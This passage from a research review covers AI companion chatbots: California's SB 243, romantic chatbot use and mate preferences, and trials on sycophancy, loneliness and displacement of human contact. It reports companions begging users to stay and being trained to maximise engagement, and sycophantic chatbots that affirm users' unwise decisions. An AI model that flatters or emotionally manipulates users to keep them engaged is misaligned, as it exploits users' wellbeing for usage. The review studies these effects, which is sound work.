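- They must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services.
- When they know that a user is a minor, they must say that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.
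- From July 2027, they must report each year on their crisis referrals and suicide protocols.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The law does not mention goodbyes, though an earlier version might have covered them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in July 2025 that the earlier version required companies to take reasonable steps to stop a companion from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals. It also required independent audits. Legislators removed both requirements before passing the bill. The remaining duties focus mainly on disclosure and crises, and a reminder after three hours does little to stop a companion from keeping someone talking for another minute each time they try to leave.

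California has since added a stricter law for minors, which Newsom signed in September 2026 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The time limit applies equally to all conversations, whatever cues the chatbot uses.

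### Other explanations for attachment to chatbots

People may become attached to chatbots without responding to any exaggerated cue, partly because they readily treat things as people. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) use the philosopher Tamar Gendler's term "alief" for an automatic response that conflicts with what a person believes. For example, someone can know that a chatbot has no feelings and still feel guilty about ignoring it.

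Very crude cues can be enough to elicit care. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford et al., 2025) describes the Tamagotchi, a digital pet of the 1990s that died if its owner neglected it, to the distress of many children. Its signals of need were much weaker than a real pet's. The paper also quotes a Replika user who knew that his companion was a program but worried about how she would manage if he could no longer talk to her. In both cases, an object passes for something in need of care, which makes it a decoy but not necessarily a supernormal stimulus.

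The British trial partly supports this explanation. Across all five levels of warmth, participants rated their comfort in sharing personal thoughts at 68 out of 100 on average, and relationship-seeking models raised that rating by only 2.5 points. Most of that comfort evidently did not depend on the model seeming to want a relationship.

Loneliness is another explanation. Muldoon and Parke argue that governments have cut back mental health services and community facilities, leaving companies to sell companionship to people with few alternatives. They also describe an "engagement–wellbeing paradox", in which a company profits from a user's dependence and so may gain by prolonging the loneliness it promises to relieve. Their argument is theoretical, but it explains why demand for companions rose during the Covid pandemic, when people could not meet.

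Random assignment should have made the groups about equally lonely, so loneliness cannot easily explain the trial's differences between warm and cold models. The model's behaviour must have caused those differences. But participants did not choose to start using a companion as people ordinarily do, so loneliness could still largely determine who starts using one outside the trial and who continues.

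Knox and colleagues list several possible causes of harmful traits in AI companions, which they present as hypotheses for others to test. These include commercial incentives, training to maximise engagement, efforts to make a character believable, and training data in which people behave the same way. For example, a chatbot may beg its user to stay because a company rewarded that behaviour, or because characters in its training data beg one another to stay.

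The ease of using a chatbot may matter as much as any social cue. One participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* contrasted the small talk and physical effort that a human relationship requires with the instant ease of AI. Ease cannot explain why moderately warm models did better than cold ones in the trial, since both took the same time and effort, but it could explain why someone opens a chatbot instead of phoning a friend. Researchers could test this by offering people a choice between a chatbot and a human listener who replies just as quickly, at any hour and for the same price, and seeing whether they still prefer the chatbot.

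## Romantic chatbots and mate preferences

Evolutionary theories of mating begin with what each sex must invest in a child. A woman who conceives faces nine months of pregnancy and, for most of human history, a long period of breastfeeding, whereas a man's minimum contribution is one act of sex. A poor choice of partner would therefore have harmed ancestral women more than men, so the theories predict that women will be choosier, especially about casual sex.

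Sexual strategies theory, which the psychologists Buss and Schmitt proposed in 1993, adds that men and women each have different preferences for short and long relationships. The theory is older than today's romantic chatbots, but it has implications for them:

| Preference | What it may have secured | What a chatbot offers |
|---|---|---|
| Men, short relationships | More partners for little courtship | Any number of willing characters |
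| Men, long relationships | A fertile and faithful partner | Youthful, attractive images and no rivals |
| Women, short relationships | Gifts, protection or an attractive father for a child | Attractive characters, but no gifts or protection |
| Women, long relationships | Commitment and help with children | Constant attention and declarations of love |

Men can therefore be expected to use romantic chatbots for sex more often than women and to care more about how the character looks, while women can be expected to care more about signs of devotion. These are average differences, and both sexes are choosy about long relationships. According to PsyPost's *Romantic attraction and evolution*, one study found that men gave more weight to looks and health, and women to intelligence, emotional stability and earning potential. Education, religion, politics and personality also influenced what people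 wanted. A chatbot can seem intelligent and even-tempered, but it has no income and cannot look after a baby, so it will probably satisfy women's long-term preferences only partly.

A chatbot partner that never refuses should appeal especially to men, who on average face more competition for mates. FORRT's *Gender Differences in Human Mate Preferences* describes a field experiment in which Russell Clark and Elaine Hatfield had assistants approach students of the opposite sex on a campus. About half of each sex agreed to a date, but about seven in ten men and no women agreed to go to bed with the stranger. Women have other reasons to like a partner without a body, which cannot make them pregnant or physically hurt them.

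Acceptance itself may also be a cue, because people learn that they are desirable when someone who could have refused them shows interest. A chatbot accepts everybody, but users may respond to its interest anyway.

### The virtual "girlfriend experience"

*Outsourcing Love*, a 2026 review by Désirée Popelka, Renzo Bianchi and Bruno Lemaitre, applies evolutionary theory to romantic chatbots. Kara-Yakoubian (2026) summarises their argument in *Study explores how virtual “girlfriend experiences” tap evolved relationship motivations*. A "girlfriend experience" originally meant a service in which an escort offered conversation and affection as well as sex. Popelka and colleagues trace it from escorts to OnlyFans, a website where subscribers pay performers for content and personal attention, and then to AI companions.

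In their account, these services appeal to several motives at once, including sexual variety, attraction to youth and beauty, companionship and control. Each step also weakens mutual choice. In ordinary dating, two people have to choose each other. An escort can still turn a client away. OnlyFans makes personal attention available to far more people, and an AI companion removes the partner's choice altogether.

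Popelka and colleagues suggest that romantic chatbots could change how people judge partners, and that such undemanding company could make the demands of a real relationship harder to tolerate. They acknowledge that direct evidence is limited and offer many of their claims as hypotheses. They leave some questions open, including whether virtual relationships replace real ones or exist alongside them. Their list of motives is broad enough to cover almost any use of a chatbot, so the review is more useful for suggesting studies than for predicting their results.

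Popelka was more definite in an interview, Swissinfo's *Digital love*, saying that men often turn to AI companions because real women have rejected them, and that some women do so because they cannot find a man who meets their expectations. About 8 per cent of the 2,312 people she surveyed in Switzerland and Germany were in a committed relationship with a virtual partner. The survey was about their use of girlfriend-experience services and may have attracted people already interested in the subject, so the share in the general population could be much lower.

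### Mismatch in studies of mating

*Evolutionary Mismatch in Mating* (Goetz, Pillsworth and colleagues, 2019) argues that modern settings can mislead both people choosing partners and the scientists who study them. It lists nine ways in which typical research participants differ from ancestral humans. The participants use social media, have temporary relationships, can easily move away, choose partners without much family control, belong to separate social circles, take part in studies at a university and have many possible partners. They are also young and have no children, whereas ancestral 20-year-olds were experienced parents.

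People once judged potential partners in person, with help from scent and the opinions of others. An online profile mostly shows what its owner chooses to reveal. Goetz and colleagues ask whether people discount this information as unreliable or give it extra weight because they have nothing else to go on. The same question applies when a chatbot professes devotion, since no mutual friend can confirm or deny the claim.

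Social media may also change how desirable people think they are. Those who consider themselves more desirable tend to expect more of a partner, so constant admiration from a chatbot could raise a user's standards. None of the studies described here tests this idea, which extends the argument by Goetz and colleagues to chatbots.

Scientists risk mistaking a response to one setting for a fixed preference. Goetz and colleagues give the example of people huddling when they are cold. The behaviour depends on the weather, but the underlying rule is to keep body temperature near a set point. They cite a survey of two leading evolutionary journals in which most samples were students or people recruited online, and 81 per cent came from Western cultures. Even if childless students like an undemanding partner, parents of young children might prefer one who can look after a child at night. Research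 on romantic chatbots has the same limitation, because it mostly concerns young adults and members of online forums.

### Who uses romantic chatbots

*Men Are Flirting With AI Chatbots More Than You Think, Survey Reveals* (Fike, 2026) describes a Talker Research poll of 2,000 American adults about mainstream chatbots such as ChatGPT. Age made more difference than sex to whether people had romantic or sexual chats with them. Among Generation Z, the youngest adults, 27 per cent reported such chats, compared with 16 per cent of millennials, 9 per cent of Generation X and 2 per cent of baby boomers.

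Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Soulmates*, surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. The publishers, the Wheatley Institute and the Institute for Family Studies, both promote marriage and family life. Fifteen per cent of participants said they often chatted with an AI that acted as a committed romantic partner. The survey also asked frequent users how they would like their human partner to change. The two surveys found these differences between men and women:

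| Answer | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| **All adults (Fike)** | | |
| Has flirted with a chatbot | 15% | 8% |
| A chatbot has aroused them | 17% | 9% |
| **Adults aged 18–30 with a partner (Willoughby and colleagues)** | | |
| Often role-plays romantically or sexually with AI | 15% | 12% |
| Often masturbates while talking to AI | 12% | 6% |
| **Frequent users with a partner (Willoughby and colleagues)** | | |
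| Wishes partner looked more like the AI | 62% | 40% |
| Wishes partner behaved more like the AI | 63% | 53% |
| Wishes talks with partner were more like those with the AI | 71% | 59% |

Estimates of overall use depend heavily on the question asked. Willoughby and colleagues cite a Gallup survey in which 10 per cent of people aged 18 to 28 reported using a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month. In their own earlier survey, a quarter of adults in their twenties reported some use of a romantic AI companion. Dolan (2025) also reports in *Romantic AI use is surprisingly common and linked to poorer mental health* that use was especially common among young men.

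### What users value

The survey answers mostly fit the predicted sex differences. Among people with partners, men were slightly more likely than women to role-play with an AI companion, but twice as likely to masturbate while talking to one. Among frequent users, men and women differed more on looks (22 percentage points) than on behaviour or conversation (10 to 12 points).

Yet the men wished for better conversation more often than for better looks. This is hard to explain if men are attracted mainly by visual sexual cues. The exact percentages are uncertain because the summary of *Secret Soulmates* gives lower overall figures for behaviour and conversation than the main text.

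Fans of fictional characters show a similar pattern. *Psychology study sheds light on the phenomenon of waifus and husbandos* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of 977 anime fans who felt a special attachment to a character. Men reported more sexual attraction and women more emotional connection. Both surveys relied on self-reports, and men may find it easier than women to admit to sexual feelings.

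In *Character style and relational judgments in human–AI romance*, Niu, She and colleagues (2026) showed 134 people aged 17 to 24 four half-minute videos of the opposite sex: an anime character, a 3D cartoon, a highly humanlike AI character and, for comparison, a human actor. Participants trusted the human more than any of the AI characters. They also saw the human as a better prospect for marriage or a committed relationship than the cartoon or the humanlike character, but not reliably better than the anime one. Women felt more intimacy toward the anime man, and men felt more passion toward the humanlike woman.

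The trust ratings suggest that people partly discount what an artificial suitor says about itself, which is relevant to the question Goetz and colleagues raised. But the researchers used only one man and one woman for each style, each with a different voice and background, and chose human actors of ordinary attractiveness. Women may have liked that particular anime character rather than the style. The participants also watched introductions instead of holding conversations, so the experiment shows little about how people respond to a chatbot that has learned about them over months of use.

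*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) provides mixed support for the theory that users want control. The study combines a survey of 43 people who had close relationships with AI, 13 interviews and an analysis of online posts. Some users wrote detailed instructions for their companion's personality, while others avoided controlling it and preferred to discover it gradually. Some saw the first time their companion challenged them as a milestone in the relationship.

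Some users want to be challenged, which makes sense if acceptance is worth more from a partner who could refuse. A chatbot that occasionally disagreed might then be more attractive than one that never did, even though it offered less of the control that Popelka and colleagues emphasise.

### Romances that begin with ordinary tasks

Many users did not set out to find a partner. Lee and colleagues interviewed 13 people, 11 of them women, and none had intended to start a romance. Some had first used the chatbot for job applications or advice about work, and others for creative writing or role-play.

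*My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 top-ranked posts on a Reddit forum for people with AI partners and found the same pattern. Only about one post in six explained how the relationship had started. In those posts, unplanned relationships outnumbered deliberate ones by about three to two, and most of the unplanned ones grew out of practical tasks. Romantic companionship was the main need in 23.3 per cent of all posts, and sex or physical intimacy in 3.2 per cent. Users mentioned ChatGPT far more often than apps designed for companionship.

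This does not refute the idea that evolved cues attract people to chatbots. Jewel beetles do not set out to find beer bottles, and people often fall in love with colleagues when they are not looking for a partner. Several of Lee and colleagues' interviewees said the chatbot made the first move by suddenly calling them "wife" or "husband", or calling itself their "boyfriend". Human romances can also start with an unexpected sign of interest.

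The posts are stronger evidence against a theory based on visual sexual cues. The largest group of posts on the forum, about a fifth, involved images of users and their companions. But users posted many of these images to celebrate an existing relationship, for instance to mark an anniversary, so the images do not show that looks initially attracted the user.

Sexual use is probably more common than the forum posts suggest. People may be reluctant to discuss it in public, and a forum with "boyfriend" in its name is likely to attract people looking for a boyfriend. Pataranutaporn and colleagues also cite an analysis of a million ChatGPT conversations in which sexual role-play was the second most common use. The researchers had no data on forum users' sex or age, and they used a language model to classify the posts; its agreement with a second model was only moderate. Women also use chatbots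 sexually. In *He is my savior, my guiding light in the dark*, a study of Chinese women's romances with AI companions, some women said that talking to the AI about sex had helped them accept their own desires.

The evidence counts against the narrow claim that romantic chatbots appeal mainly by exaggerating visual sexual cues. The broader theory still fits the evidence, partly because it allows for so many motives. Culture could also produce the same differences between men and women, if men learn to pursue sex and women learn to value intimacy.

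An experiment could test the theory more rigorously by varying a chatbot's looks and its signs of devotion independently. The theory predicts that looks will matter more to men and devotion more to women. If both sexes responded equally to both, this prediction would be wrong, although a devoted chatbot might still be a supernormal stimulus for everyone. Repeating the experiment in several cultures would help to show how much of any sex difference comes from upbringing.

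### Dating, relationships and births

Willoughby and colleagues compared participants who often both chatted and role-played with a romantic AI (9 per cent of the sample) with everyone else. After adjusting for age, sex, sexual orientation, education and religious attendance, they estimated the chance that each group would report a high-quality relationship:

| Relationship quality | Regular AI users | Everyone else |
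|---|---|---|
| Highly stable | 28% | 42% |
| High-quality communication | 74% | 82% |
| Highly satisfying | 57% | 49% |

The higher satisfaction came specifically from physical intimacy, and regular users also reported more sex with their partner. If AI were generally replacing sex, one would expect them to report less. Regular users also watched more pornography and masturbated more, so a strong sex drive might explain all of these differences. Because respondents answered the survey only once, it cannot show whether AI use made relationships less stable or people in unstable relationships turned to AI.

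Secrecy could also harm a relationship, however attractive the chatbot is. In the poll that Fike describes, 24 per cent of Americans considered flirting with AI to be cheating. In *Secret Soulmates*, 69 per cent of the frequent users who were hiding their use said it was important that their partner did not learn its full extent.

It is unclear how often people choose an AI partner when they could have a human one. In *Secret Soulmates*, 54 per cent of users said they had used AI to replace specific human relationships, but 68 per cent thought it enhanced their real ones. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe 72.1 per cent of forum users as single, but that figure includes posts that didn't mention a partner. Only 1.1 per cent of posts explicitly described replacing a human relationship. One woman compared choosing a chatbot over a man to choosing filet mignon over an old hot dog, but the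 forum cannot show how many people share her preference.

Dolan (2025), in *Are AI lovers replacing real romantic partners?*, reports on a survey of 503 Chinese users of virtual partners. These relationships were linked to both stronger and weaker intentions to marry, through different psychological pathways. Intentions are a poor substitute for marriage records, since people who want to marry may not find a partner, and people who don't may change their minds.

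Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study that combined interviews with two years of Reddit posts by nearly 2,000 Replika users. Talayeh Aledavood, who worked on the study, said that AI companions make human relationships seem more demanding and that people eventually "stop reaching out". Popelka and colleagues feared this, but changes in the language of online posts do not show how many dates people went on or how many relationships ended.

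None of these studies randomly assigned people to use a romantic chatbot or go without one, so they cannot show how chatbots affect dating or partnership. The experiment that Lim and colleagues cite did test cause and effect, and found that flirting with a virtual character increased desire for a real partner, but it tested only a brief encounter. A longer trial could assign some regular users to stop for several months and others to continue, and record dates, time with partners and break-ups in both groups.

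The effect on births is even less certain. None of the studies described here measured it, and Popelka called it a key question for the coming years. Even a large effect on users would have a limited effect on total births. If 10 per cent of potential parents had an AI partner and had a fifth fewer children as a result, births would fall by 2 per cent. Birth rates in many countries were falling before romantic chatbots became common, so a decline since then is not evidence that chatbots caused it.

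## Whether AI company changes how people value and seek one another

A chatbot could make friends and partners seem less satisfying (a contrast effect), replace time or contact with them (displacement), or do both.

In 1959, the psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut proposed that satisfaction with a relationship depends on how it compares with what a person has come to expect, and that commitment depends on how it compares with the best alternative.

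Suppose a woman gets 6 points of value from an evening with a friend and 4 from an evening with a chatbot, and she expects 5 from people. She goes out and comes home satisfied. If the chatbot's attentiveness raises her expectations of people to 7, she still goes out, because 6 is more than 4, but she comes home disappointed. If her expectations stay at 5 but a better chatbot makes the evening at home worth 7, she stays in and misses a conversation she would have enjoyed.

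Some users describe something like a contrast effect. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), an interview study of intimacy with AI, concludes that steady validation sets a standard no human partner can sustain. One participant said that AI outperformed real friends because they didn't have to consider its preferences or make extra effort. The appeal here is again the absence of a drawback more than an exaggerated cue. The same participant was among eight who thought an AI relationship could complement a human romance.

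Interviews cannot show whether AI lowered people's opinion of their friends or whether they were already disappointed in them. Larger replications failed to confirm the result of Kenrick's centrefold experiment, which is a reason to look for large randomised trials here.

### Sycophantic advice and satisfaction with people

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five studies with 3,075 American adults for *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. Training on ratings can make a chatbot sycophantic, but the researchers controlled sycophancy through instructions to GPT-4o. One version agreed with users and supported their reasoning. A neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides, and its responses were run through the model again to remove any validating language. Some studies added a challenging version that questioned the user's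 views.

In the first study, 228 people said what they would want from a conversation about a personal problem. They wanted more emotional support and more recognition of their strengths from someone close to them than from AI, but about the same amount of practical information from both. In the second, 391 people discussed a problem with a chatbot. They rated a sycophantic version higher than a neutral one for emotional support and recognition, but not for information. Sycophancy therefore strengthened what people mainly look for in friends, which supports the idea that affirmation is a social cue.

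The third study tested the effect of a single conversation on 592 people, who had each named someone they would normally ask for advice. After talking to the sycophantic chatbot, they expected that making that person understand them would take more effort (by 0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through (by 0.26 standard deviations). The first result suggests a contrast effect, and the second could lead to displacement if people then don't go to the person they named.

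The fourth study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of the three chatbots or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal decisions, many of them unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. The sycophantic group differed from the neutral group as follows:

| Outcome | Difference in standard deviations |
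|---|---|
| Preference for close people over AI as a source of advice | 0.19 lower |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 0.20 lower |
| Feeling understood by other people | 0.08 lower (could be due to chance) |
| Time spent with other people | 0.03 lower (could be due to chance) |

On seven-point scales, the gap between people's inclination to ask close others and their inclination to ask the chatbot was 0.37 points narrower in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The sycophantic group spent as much time with others but was slightly less satisfied with social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70. Both groups were fairly satisfied.

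It is unclear which chatbot caused the difference, because the group without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys, while the researchers measured social satisfaction weekly. The difference may have been a harmful contrast effect, in which the sycophantic chatbot made friends seem less understanding, or a harmless one, in which the neutral chatbot, which offered no validation, made them seem more understanding.

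Ibrahim and colleagues think satisfaction fell because the chatbot came close to matching the people in participants' lives. Participants felt better understood by people than by AI, but the gap was 0.56 points with the neutral chatbot and only 0.13 with the sycophantic one. This gap statistically accounted for 41 per cent of the difference in satisfaction, while feeling understood by the AI did not account for it on its own.

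That analysis is weaker evidence of a contrast effect than it seems. The gap compares how well people feel understood by AI with how well they feel understood by friends and family. The second rating would be related to social satisfaction whatever the chatbot did, and the sycophantic chatbot mainly raised the first. The analysis could therefore connect the chatbot to satisfaction even if feeling understood by AI had no effect on satisfaction.

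Another possibility is that a chatbot that takes the user's side in every quarrel makes the user resent the other person. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single sycophantic conversation did not make users blame the other person more. A series of twelve such conversations might still have that effect.

In the fifth study, 500 people exchanged a few messages with each of the three chatbots, without knowing how they differed, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. This shows that people prefer an affirming chatbot to a less affirming one, but the study did not test whether they prefer it to a friend.

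### A choice between a chatbot and a stranger

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, did offer a human alternative, which comes closer to the third part of the four-part test. In three studies with 1,951 participants in all, people recalled a recent emotional experience and chose to discuss it with either a chatbot or another participant. Between 63 and 76 per cent chose the chatbot.

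This is weak evidence for a supernormal stimulus because those who chose the chatbot seem to have been avoiding a drawback of human company. They expected a person to be slightly more supportive but much more judgemental, and the human they could have chosen was a stranger. A separate trial asked people whom they would talk to about personal issues, without mentioning strangers. In that trial, 82 per cent said they would choose a human and 25 per cent said they would choose AI, with the option to choose both.

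In two of the three studies, participants then had a five-minute text conversation with a human or an AI, assigned at random regardless of which they had asked for. Participants rated the AI more empathic and enjoyable than the human only if they had asked for AI. Yet a language model's empathy scores for the AI's messages did not differ between participants who had asked for AI and those who had asked for a human. As with pictures labelled as AI-generated, people's responses depended partly on their prior attitudes.

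Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to AI said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a stranger. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that using a source of support once makes people more likely to return to it.

A short conversation with a human stranger changed people's preference between AI and human company more than a short conversation with AI did. Of those assigned to AI, about 68 per cent had chosen it beforehand, and that share barely rose afterwards. Of those assigned to a stranger, about 62 per cent had first chosen AI, and that share fell by some 17 percentage points. People found the stranger much less judgemental than they had expected.

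### A month of daily conversations with ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a longer trial, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and analysed results from 981 of them. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or any topic they liked.

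On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Since every group used ChatGPT, Fang and colleagues could not tell whether it caused either change. Holidays or the time of year might have caused them.

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier and socialised less at the end of the trial, even after adjustment for their initial levels of both. The researchers did not set how long people talked, so those whose social lives were already getting worse may have talked more. Lost time is an unlikely explanation, because participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged 28.

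The evidence about the type of conversation is better because participants were randomly assigned to it. For the same amount of use, people assigned to personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who could discuss anything, and both voice groups ended slightly less lonely than the text group. Participants spent 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 4.4 with text. If a lively voice is a social cue, strengthening it kept people talking a little longer without making the typical user lonelier. The advantage of voice over text disappeared among heavy users.

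Shi and colleagues used the same trial to study preferences. Before and after the month, participants said whether they would choose AI, and separately whether they would choose a human, to talk about personal issues:

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Any topic | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

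Personal conversations shifted preferences from people towards AI, though many more participants still chose a human than an AI at the end. This shift is stronger evidence of a change in preference than the five-minute conversations provide.

However, the personal group was already 11 points more willing than the non-personal group to choose AI at the start of the study. Random assignment would rarely produce a gap that large in groups of about 330. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the analysis, so different kinds of people may have dropped out of each group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for starting preference, but that cannot remove every other difference between the groups.

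*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that people drift into using chatbots for emotional support. For example, someone asks for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague who caused it and receives sympathy. The next time something goes wrong, the chatbot is a more obvious place to turn. The paper compares this to a friendship at work, which begins with a shared task.

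Results from the group that could discuss anything partly support the argument. Only about 10 per cent of its conversations concerned emotional support, yet its willingness to choose AI rose almost as much as the personal group's. Its willingness to choose a human fell, but the drop did not differ reliably from that in the non-personal group. The non-personal group, which discussed subjects such as the history of technology, barely changed its preferences. Talking to a chatbot every day apparently did little to change preferences unless the conversation became personal.

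The researchers want companies to notify users when a conversation moves from a task to emotional support. They also want laws such as California's SB 243 to clearly cover general-purpose assistants. They acknowledge that stated preferences may not match behaviour, so a person who says she would take a problem to AI may still phone her sister.

### Displacement before chatbots

Researchers have worried since the early years of the web that being online might displace social contact. In 1998, Robert Kraut and his colleagues reported that new internet users had become less socially involved. In *Internet Paradox Revisited*, they returned to 208 of the same people after three years and found that the negative effects had faded.

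Social media revived the worry that new media take time away from other people. Jeffrey Hall (2024) concludes in *Ten Myths About the Effect of Social Media Use on Well-Being* that social media mostly took time from television and other internet use. People who gave it up for experiments tended to browse the web, work or do housework instead. In three studies, they had less of some kinds of contact, such as phone calls, messages or conversations with acquaintances, on the days they abstained.

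These results are a reason for caution about AI, but the comparison is imperfect. People use social media partly to talk to one another, so giving it up removes some human contact, while giving up a chatbot doesn't.

### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants temporarily. Between May and July 2026, they randomly assigned 306 people to stop for fourteen days and a comparison group of 319 to stop for one. The one-day break made it harder for the comparison group to guess the study's purpose. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

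Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. In-person contact rose by 0.18 and social support by 0.10. Mood, general wellbeing and working time did not reliably change. Two weeks after the break ended, the fourteen-day group was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely.

The effect on loneliness is small and uncertain, with a margin of error running from roughly 0.01 to 0.19 standard deviations. Dolan (2026) notes in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* that the researchers designed the study to detect a difference of at least 0.30. More people also dropped out of the one-day group (26 per cent, against 14), although adjusting for this gave similar results.

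Participants knew they had given up AI, and some may have expected to feel more sociable. But if they had simply wanted to report an improvement, their mood ratings would probably have risen too. The sample included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who depended on it most.

### Why the trials disagree about contact

Zhao and colleagues found that people had more contact with others without AI, while Ibrahim and colleagues found that sycophancy made no difference to social time. The results probably differ mainly because the trials made different comparisons. Zhao compared people who had AI with people who did not. Ibrahim's sycophantic and neutral groups both had a chatbot and followed the same schedule of conversations. If chatting took time from friends, it took about the same amount in both groups, so the trial could not detect it. Fang's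 trial has the same limitation.

The participants' habits also differed. Ibrahim and Fang added conversations to people's existing routines, whereas Zhao took away a tool that participants already relied on. Zhao told Dolan that her team chose this design because so many earlier experiments had asked people to start using AI. In her study, loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but the drop did not depend on how many minutes a day they had used it. One would expect this pattern if people gradually stop asking others for help as they get used to asking AI.

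Taking AI away may not simply reverse the effect of adopting it. Someone who suddenly loses an assistant might ask friends for help for a few days and then find another website. The daily surveys give some evidence against such a short-lived change, because the difference in contact between the groups grew over the two weeks. A longer break would show whether the difference lasts.

The disagreement is also smaller than it first appears. In the daily surveys, the fourteen-day group met more people, but its average increase in time spent socialising, 0.13 standard deviations, could have been due to chance. Ibrahim's measure was also time spent socialising. People may have had more short exchanges without spending many more hours with others.

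Surveys of companion users agree with Zhao's trial but cannot establish cause. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) link sustained social use of Character.AI to less time with people in person. *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults* relies on users' belief that AI has replaced time with others, and they may be mistaken.

### Displacement without a social cue

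Productivity, rather than company, was the most frequent use of AI for 84.4 per cent of Zhao's participants. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2 per cent of the topics in their past conversations. During the break, some asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues instead of asking AI.

A chatbot can replace a call to a parent about a recipe just by being quicker, even if it is no warmer or more attentive than the parent. A good cookbook might have replaced the same call. The parent and child also lose the conversation that would have followed the question. If AI reduces contact in this way, it does not have to be a supernormal stimulus to do so, and making chatbots less affectionate would not prevent it.

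Requests for help probably explain only part of the result. In written answers, 7.7 per cent of the fourteen-day group mentioned turning to people for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI. If they alone accounted for the average fall in loneliness of 0.10 standard deviations, their own loneliness would have had to fall by about 1.3 standard deviations on average, which is implausibly large. Others may have done the same without mentioning it. A larger share, 18.8 per cent, described seeking more interaction in general, and 9.2 per cent mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions.

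Social cues may still contribute, because an assistant can praise and sympathise while it helps with an email. Researchers could separate their effect from that of convenience by assigning regular users to their usual assistant, to one that does the same tasks without praise, sympathy or small talk, or to no assistant. If people with the plain assistant saw others as rarely as those with the usual one, convenience would be enough to explain the displacement. If people with the plain assistant saw others as often as those with no assistant, the social cues would be responsible.

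## Loneliness and wellbeing among people who use AI companions

Psychologists usually define loneliness as an unpleasant gap between the social connection people have and the connection they want, so it doesn't depend only on how many people they see. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a powerful state that urges people to seek company. In that respect it resembles hunger. A chatbot might ease loneliness by helping people connect with others, or it might only weaken their urge to do so.

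### What the scales measure

The UCLA Loneliness Scale has 20 statements, such as "I am no longer close to anyone". People score each from 0 to 3 by how often they feel that way, for a total of 0 to 60. A three-item version covers lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated. Researchers can ask how lonely people feel now or how lonely they have felt over the past two weeks, and a pleasant conversation may change the first answer without changing the second.

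Wellbeing scales cover more than loneliness. The one Zhang and colleagues used in their study of Character.AI has items on life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support from others. A person's score can therefore fall because of an illness or a lost job, even if their friendships are unchanged.

Talking to a chatbot can relieve loneliness for an evening without reducing it over a year, even when both are measured on the same scale. Suppose a woman scores 40 out of 100 for loneliness. Half an hour with a chatbot in the evening lowers her score by 6 points, but it returns to 40 by morning. Tests before and after each conversation would show a benefit every time, but a test on a random morning a year later would show none.

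Suppose she also phones her sister less, and her morning score rises by 0.1 points a week. After a year it is just over 45. Talking to the chatbot still lowers it by 6 points each evening, to about 39, so her best hour of the day is hardly better than an ordinary morning used to be. The opposite could also happen if practising conversation with a chatbot gave her the confidence to make friends.

### Relief after a conversation

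The best evidence of benefit comes from De Freitas and his colleagues, whose studies appeared in the *Journal of Consumer Research* as *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026). In one experiment, which their 2024 working paper describes in detail, people spent 15 minutes on one of five activities and rated their loneliness from 0 to 100 before and after:

| Activity | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
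| Chatting with an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with a chatbot they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatting with a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 (could be due to chance) |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

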